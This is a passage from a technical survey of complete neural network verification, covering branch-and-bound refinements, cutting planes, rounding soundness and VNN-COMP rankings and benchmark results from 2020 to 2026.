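The scalability of the whole approach also depends on which neuron the verifier splits, according to *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026). The rule that Wang and colleagues used in the comparison above estimates from a formula how much each split would improve the bound. A more careful rule computes the actual bounds for a few of the best candidates. It reduced the average number of subproblems from 509,609 to 208,018 and the time from 226 seconds to 118. On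 a deeper network, it reduced the subproblems from 205 to 41, but the time only from 6.1 seconds to 5.7. A better choice takes longer to make, so Ferrari and colleagues weigh the expected improvement against the time needed to compute it.

### Tighter bounds for each subproblem

Joint constraints on several neurons, such as r1 + r2 ≤ 2 on the small network, also reduce splitting. MN-BaB, the verifier of Ferrari and colleagues, adds them with a multiplier γ, much as β-CROWN adds splits:

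y = r1 + r2 ≤ r1 + r2 − γ·(r1 + r2 − 2)

At γ = 1, the right-hand side equals 2. The method helped most on larger networks and on networks not trained to be easy to verify, where each split achieves little. Ferrari and colleagues report gains of up to 28% in certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the tool can prove robust.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which adds linear constraints called cutting planes, or cuts, to bound propagation. The cuts can involve neurons in any layers and the variables that mark each ReLU as active or inactive in the mixed-integer encoding. A mixed-integer solver generates them on the CPU, with its own branching switched off, while the GPU does the splitting. Zhang and colleagues were the first to solve every instance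 of the oval20 benchmark, in under 5 seconds on average. On large networks, however, the solver may not produce any cuts before time runs out.

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) introduces BICCOS, which avoids that solver by taking cuts from the search itself. Suppose BICCOS has proved that there is no counterexample in the subproblem where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active, so a1 + a3 ≥ 1, where a is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. This cut can tighten bounds in other subproblems, even where BICCOS has split neither neuron. BICCOS also checks whether fewer neurons would have been enough for the proof, because a cut with fewer neurons excludes more cases.

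### Activations other than ReLU

When the tool splits a ReLU at zero, each side is linear. A sine or sigmoid is still curved after any split, so splitting narrows the gap between its linear upper and lower bounds but doesn't close it. Ferrari and colleagues note that branch-and-bound is complete only for piecewise linear activations.

GenBaB, Shi and colleagues' framework, searches for the split point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on both sides of the split. It computes these points for many ranges in advance and stores them in a table, so lookups during verification take almost no time. It can also split the inputs of operations such as multiplication, which transformers use. On one network with sine activations, the share of instances verified rose from 4% to 60%.

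### Reusing partial proofs: Clip-and-Verify

A bound that fails on a whole subproblem may still prove part of it. In the small network, y ≤ x1 + 2 already proves the property wherever x1 is at most 0.5, so only inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1 remain. On that smaller box, z1 and z2 both lie between −0.5 and 2, and new upper lines give

y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

This proves the property without any split. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, call shrinking the box in this way relaxed clipping.

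Their other technique, complete clipping, uses the constraints to tighten l and u for individual neurons. β-CROWN can do this in principle, but it is too slow with so many neurons, so most implementations keep the l and u they computed at the start. In the example with the third neuron, β-CROWN limited r3 to 1.0 instead of its true maximum of 0.5 because it used an outdated upper limit of 1.5 on z3. The constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 0 lowers that limit to 0.5, so the ReLU's output cannot exceed 0.5 either. Relaxed clipping would not help here, because x1 and x2 can each still take any value from −1 to 1.

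Zhou, Chavez and colleagues tested complete clipping on ACAS Xu, on lsnc (stability of neural controllers) and on nn4sys (networks used in computer systems such as databases):

| Benchmark | Subproblems before | Subproblems after | Time before | Time after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lsnc | 142,293,985 | 5,334,421 | 115 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7,154,387 | 1,533,068 | 281 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4,440,252 | 2,141,288 | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

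On lsnc, clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only about a quarter. On nn4sys, the extra work on each subproblem took more time than clipping saved. Across all three benchmarks, clipping let the tool verify only one more instance.

It made more difference on four image benchmarks. β-CROWN verified 334 instances alone, 347 with BICCOS, 351 with clipping, and 366 with both. No tool could verify more than 426, so 60 instances remained open even with both additions.

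### NeuralSAT: learning from failed branches

NeuralSAT does a similar search using a method from SMT solving. It follows the standard DPLL(T) scheme, in which a logic solver treats the sign of each neuron as a true-or-false choice. A second component, which in NeuralSAT computes bounds on the network, checks whether the choices so far could still lead to a counterexample. If they could not, the solver works out which choices conflict and records a clause that forbids that combination everywhere in the search. If neurons 1 and 3 cannot both be inactive, for example, the clause is "neuron 1 is active or neuron 3 is active". BICCOS encodes the same fact as the cut a1 + a3 ≥ 1. The clause rules out branches by logic, while the cut also tightens the numerical bound before the tool has split on either neuron. Ladner and colleagues describe NeuralSAT as needing no tuning for individual benchmarks.

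### Exponential growth

Splitting still makes the search tree grow exponentially, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes, and additions such as tighter bounds after each split can only limit that growth. If nothing is proved along the way, 20 levels of splits produce about a million subproblems and 40 levels about a trillion. Processing subproblems a thousand times faster therefore allows only ten more levels in the same time.

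The hardest control task that Zhou, Chavez and colleagues tried, a flying robot in two dimensions, took about 29 hours and 1.47 billion subproblems with complete clipping. Without clipping, the tool had not finished after three days.

### Rounding

GPUs are fastest with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. If the exact upper bound on y were 2.50000001, 32-bit arithmetic would round it to 2.5, and the tool would report the property as proved even though the exact bound does not prove it. Ladner and colleagues point out that the software that runs the network also rounds, while many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic.

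A tool can guard against its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, but this takes time. Of the twelve entrants that Bak and colleagues list for 2021, only ERAN used arithmetic that was sound in this sense. ERAN used 64-bit numbers, which are up to 16 times slower than 32-bit numbers on some GPUs, and performed four times as many operations, so it could be up to 64 times slower. The guarantee did not cover the linear-programming solver that ERAN called for part of the work.

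PyRAT's developers also claim floating-point soundness. They made the claim without restriction in their 2025 description (Kaulen and colleagues), when PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU. In the 2026 description, they claimed only "floating-point soundness on CPU". PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU that year, so the claim does not cover any bounds it computed on the GPU.

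## How did the entrants converge from 2020 to 2026, and how far do their methods scale?

α,β-CROWN has won all six editions that had a ranking. The first edition, in 2020, had none, and all its entrants ran on CPUs. In 2021 α,β-CROWN won with bound propagation and branch-and-bound on a GPU. VeriNet, which also propagates linear bounds, came second on a CPU. The table shows the top three since then, and how many teams chose a machine with a GPU.

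| Edition | First | Second | Third | Teams on GPU machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | α,β-CROWN (bound propagation, GPU) | MN-BaB (bound propagation, GPU) | VeriNet (bound propagation, GPU) | 3 of 11 |
| 2023 | α,β-CROWN (bound propagation, GPU) | Marabou (SMT-style search, CPU) | PyRAT (abstract interpretation, CPU) | 2 of 7 |
| 2024 | α,β-CROWN (bound propagation, GPU) | PyRAT (abstract interpretation, CPU) | Marabou (SMT-style search, CPU) | 4 of 8 |
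| 2025 | α,β-CROWN (bound propagation, GPU) | NeuralSAT (clause learning and bound propagation, GPU) | PyRAT (zonotopes, CPU) | 4 of 7 |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN (bound propagation, GPU) | Vibecheck (several methods, GPU) | PyRAT (zonotopes, GPU) | 10 of 13 |

The official 2024 ranking understates NeuralSAT's performance. It scored 0 because its answers were in a slightly different format from the one the scoring script expected. After Brix and colleagues corrected for this, NeuralSAT came second with 1,113.1 points, ahead of PyRAT with 1,000.8 and Marabou with 751.0. Marabou had come second in 2023, but according to a footnote in Brix and colleagues' report on that year, the α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou's entry was unsound on the vision-transformer benchmark, ViT, where the optimiser it called could report that no counterexample existed when one did.

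### The organisers' statement

The organisers had noted a convergence by the 2024 report at the latest, where Brix and colleagues wrote that the best tools "seem to converge to GPU-enabled linear bound propagation methods" with branch-and-bound. Kaulen and colleagues repeated the sentence in 2025. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues dropped the hedge and wrote that the best tools use this approach.

The top three places fit the statement well in 2022 and 2026, but much less well in the years between. Only three of the eleven teams used GPU machines in 2022, and they took the top three places. MN-BaB and VeriNet did not return in 2023, and two CPU tools moved up. The second and third places therefore depend partly on who entered, and a CPU tool in third place doesn't show that its method had caught up.

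Changes in the tools themselves are better evidence. In 2024, CORA relied mainly on polynomial zonotopes, a curved variant of the zonotope. A year later, it used ordinary zonotopes and processed them in batches on a GPU. By 2023, nnenum, which is built on star sets, had added bounds similar to CROWN's.

PyRAT moved from a CPU machine to a GPU machine in 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of instances it solved rose from 46% to 59.5% on the image benchmark CIFAR100, and from 27% to 84% on nn4sys. These gains can't all be attributed to the GPU, because PyRAT also had two years of other improvements.

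### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University describe their new entrant, Vibecheck, as "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote the code from their instructions. They used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, over two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. In the regular track, Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 points against α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0, and the organisers marked none of its answers incorrect. More than half of the gap comes from the traffic-sign recognition benchmark, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22.

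Vibecheck tunes its ReLU slopes in the style of α-CROWN and splits on a GPU, which supports the organisers' statement. Bak's team also entered nnenum, which came eleventh with 489.3 points. The two entries are about the closest the competition has to a comparison of old and new methods from one team, though nnenum attempted far fewer benchmarks.

Vibecheck is weaker evidence than an independently invented verifier would be, because the methods and α,β-CROWN's source code were already public. Vibecheck also uses zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming, so its score doesn't show that bound propagation has made those methods unnecessary.

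### Methods that survived

NNV still uses star sets. It came fifth in 2026 with 1,149.5 points, about half the winner's total. It uses the GPU only for a statistical method that does not prove anything with certainty. Its Python successor, n2v, also uses star sets and came eighth.

α,β-CROWN itself has kept a mixed-integer mode for smaller networks, in which it computes tight bounds first and then hands the problem to a solver. MN-BaB had something similar in 2022, when its team chose a mode by hand for each benchmark, as Müller and colleagues record. Bright, a GPU verifier that first entered in 2026, can also pass subproblems to a mixed-integer solver.

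The leading tools are alike mainly in how they search. They try to find a counterexample, compute bounds that are quick to compute, and split what remains in large batches on a GPU. They differ more in how they calculate the bounds. PyRAT and CORA push zonotopes forwards through the network, while α,β-CROWN works backwards from the output. The organisers are right about the 2026 leaders if "linear bound propagation" covers both approaches, but the third-placed tool is an exception if the term means only the CROWN family.

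### What the scores reward

Because all benchmarks have equal weight, a tool gains by supporting many kinds of network. Bright, which handles only ReLU networks with standard layers, entered 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 and came seventh, while PyRAT came third. On those 11 benchmarks, Bright scored about 1,000 in total and PyRAT scored 995. Bright's team had chosen benchmarks that suited it, but the four-place gap reflects coverage more than speed or precision.

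Teams can also tune their tools to each benchmark, whereas a practitioner with a new network starts with untuned tools. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024), a study from Leiden University, tested verifiers on 79 networks from the practitioner's point of view. No single verifier was best on all instances. Different tools did well on different problems, so running several could give answers more efficiently than running any one alone. The study covers only robustness to small input changes and predates the 2026 tools.

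The 2026 benchmark totals give less evidence that the top tools have complementary strengths. Another tool solved more instances than α,β-CROWN only on ViT and TinyImageNet, and on TinyImageNet the difference was one instance. The tools could still complement each other, since two tools may each solve 80 instances without solving the same 80.

A more obvious concern is that the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, one of them with outside collaborators. For three of these (CIFAR100, TinyImageNet and ViT), the team removed instances that plain CROWN could prove. This made the benchmarks harder, but it also removed points that a simple verifier would have earned.

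α,β-CROWN's team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, but the scores suggest that this did not decide first place. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on all 17 of the others and fell short only on three of its team's seven. Without those seven, its lead over Vibecheck would grow from 65 points to 68. The choice of benchmarks matters more further down the ranking, where PyRAT averaged 84 points on the other 17 and 54 on the team's seven.

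### Wrong answers

The organisers count incorrect results together with SAT answers that lack a valid counterexample. In the regular tracks since 2024, the counts were:

| Edition | Results marked incorrect |
| --- | --- |
| 2024, official | Marabou 403, NeuralSAT 281, CORA 101, nnenum 2 |
| 2025, exact check | SobolBox 55, NeuralSAT 5, CORA 2 |
| 2025, small tolerance | SobolBox 437, CORA 20, NNV 19, NeuralSAT 17, PyRAT 2 |
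| 2026 | Agate 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, CORA 1, α,β-CROWN 1 |

These are not counts of false proofs. The format problem explains the 2024 figures for NeuralSAT and CORA, and Agate's developer blames a late bug that made the tool's counterexamples invalid. All but one of Marabou's 403 errors were on the safeNLP benchmark.

The year 2025 has two rows because Kaulen and colleagues scored that edition twice, once with an exact check of counterexamples and once allowing for a rounding error of up to one millionth. The looser check accepted more counterexamples, which changed 382 of SobolBox's UNSAT answers from correct to incorrect.

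Errors can also change the ranking. NeuralSAT's 94 errors in 2026 were all on safeNLP and SoundnessBench, and they reduced its score on both to zero. If it had answered "unknown" on those 94 instances, it would have scored about 1,866 points and taken third place from PyRAT. α,β-CROWN made its only error on SoundnessBench, where it solved 59 of the 60 instances but scored lower than Vibecheck, which solved 53.

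### How large are the networks?

The largest network in the 2020 competition had 855,600 parameters. In 2022 the organisers added VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million, and by 2026 they had not added a larger one. Parameter count is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. The table compares the 2026 results of α,β-CROWN and third-placed PyRAT on seven benchmarks, with network sizes from Ladner and colleagues.

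| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
| CIFAR100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
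| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| lsnc_relu (controller stability) | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |

VGGNet16, with 138 million parameters, was easier for PyRAT than lsnc_relu, with 275 parameters. On lsnc_relu, PyRAT's eight answers were all counterexamples, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 68 properties that hold. Time limits partly explain the difference, averaging 20 minutes per instance on VGGNet16 and 27 seconds on lsnc_relu.

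How hard a property is to verify also depends heavily on how far the inputs can move. Some VGGNet16 properties let only one pixel change, while others let every pixel change. A small change to one pixel leaves few neurons unstable, however many weights the network has. In 2024 nnenum proved 13 of the 18 VGGNet16 properties on a CPU. On lsnc_relu, the property covers a ring-shaped region around the point where the controlled aircraft should settle, and a neuron can easily change sign within that region.

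The TLL networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so splitting the inputs works well. Even SobolBox, which does not prove its answers, answered all 32 of these instances correctly.

The ViT networks are small because their designers used fewer layers and attention heads. Even so, their multiplications and their softmax (which turns scores into proportions) stay non-linear after a split. α,β-CROWN's share of solved instances on the ViT benchmark rose from 42% in 2024 to 61.5% in 2026, a larger gain than on CIFAR100 or TinyImageNet.

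ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances in 2026. The proofs may be valid, but this benchmark is a poor test of that because its designers removed nearly all the instances with counterexamples. A tool that always answered UNSAT would score about as well. Ladner and colleagues include a warning that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools, and ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere.

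In the language benchmark, safeNLP, the verified network is also small. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters takes those numbers as input. The verifier checks only the classifier, not the language model.

### Training and time limits

How a network was trained can affect the difficulty of verifying it more than its size or the size of the perturbation. Certified training, which optimises a network partly for provable robustness, tends to make verification easier. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 tasks (2,994) timed out, and these alone would take about 35 days of computing if run one after another.

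| Dataset and perturbation | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

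On CIFAR-10, the wide network with the larger perturbation had less than a tenth as many timeouts as the one with the smaller perturbation, probably because training a network to withstand large perturbations leaves it with fewer unstable neurons. Such training also lowers accuracy, which here fell from 85% to 58%.

Timeouts also make it hard to tell which network is more robust. At 2/255, the wide network appears less robust than the standard one, with a certified accuracy of 60.28% against 66.04%. But if every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would be the more robust one, at 74.61% against 72.62%.

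Kaulen turned a sample of these tasks into a 2026 benchmark of 60 instances, 18 of them chosen from those that had timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 instances, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

### How much did the tools solve in 2026?

Across the regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%. Kaulen's other entry, SuperSimple, solved 1,551, or 46%, even though it is deliberately basic and ran on a CPU machine. It runs a standard attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without splitting if none of them settles the instance.

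| | Counterexamples found | Properties proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 |

The basic attack found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, but SuperSimple proved only 27% as many properties. The more sophisticated tools therefore improve mainly on proving properties. Some benchmarks no longer distinguish between the tools. For example, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances on malbeware, a malware detection benchmark.

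SafeNLP also inflates the totals, because almost a third of all instances come from it and many of those are easy. Without it, SuperSimple's share falls to 32% and α,β-CROWN's to 91%.

### Giving up certainty for scale

NNV's team has added a mode for networks and inputs that are too large for its star sets. It runs the network on sampled inputs and uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique, to calculate a range that should contain the outputs for a chosen share of further samples. Most of the computation is in running the network many times, which takes far less work than tracking every unstable neuron.

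The result is probabilistic. If the range contains 99.9% of outputs, one input in a thousand can still violate the property. Adversarial examples can occupy a much smaller share of the input region than that, so random sampling may never find one. In the competition, an UNSAT answer reached this way can earn as many points as a proof.
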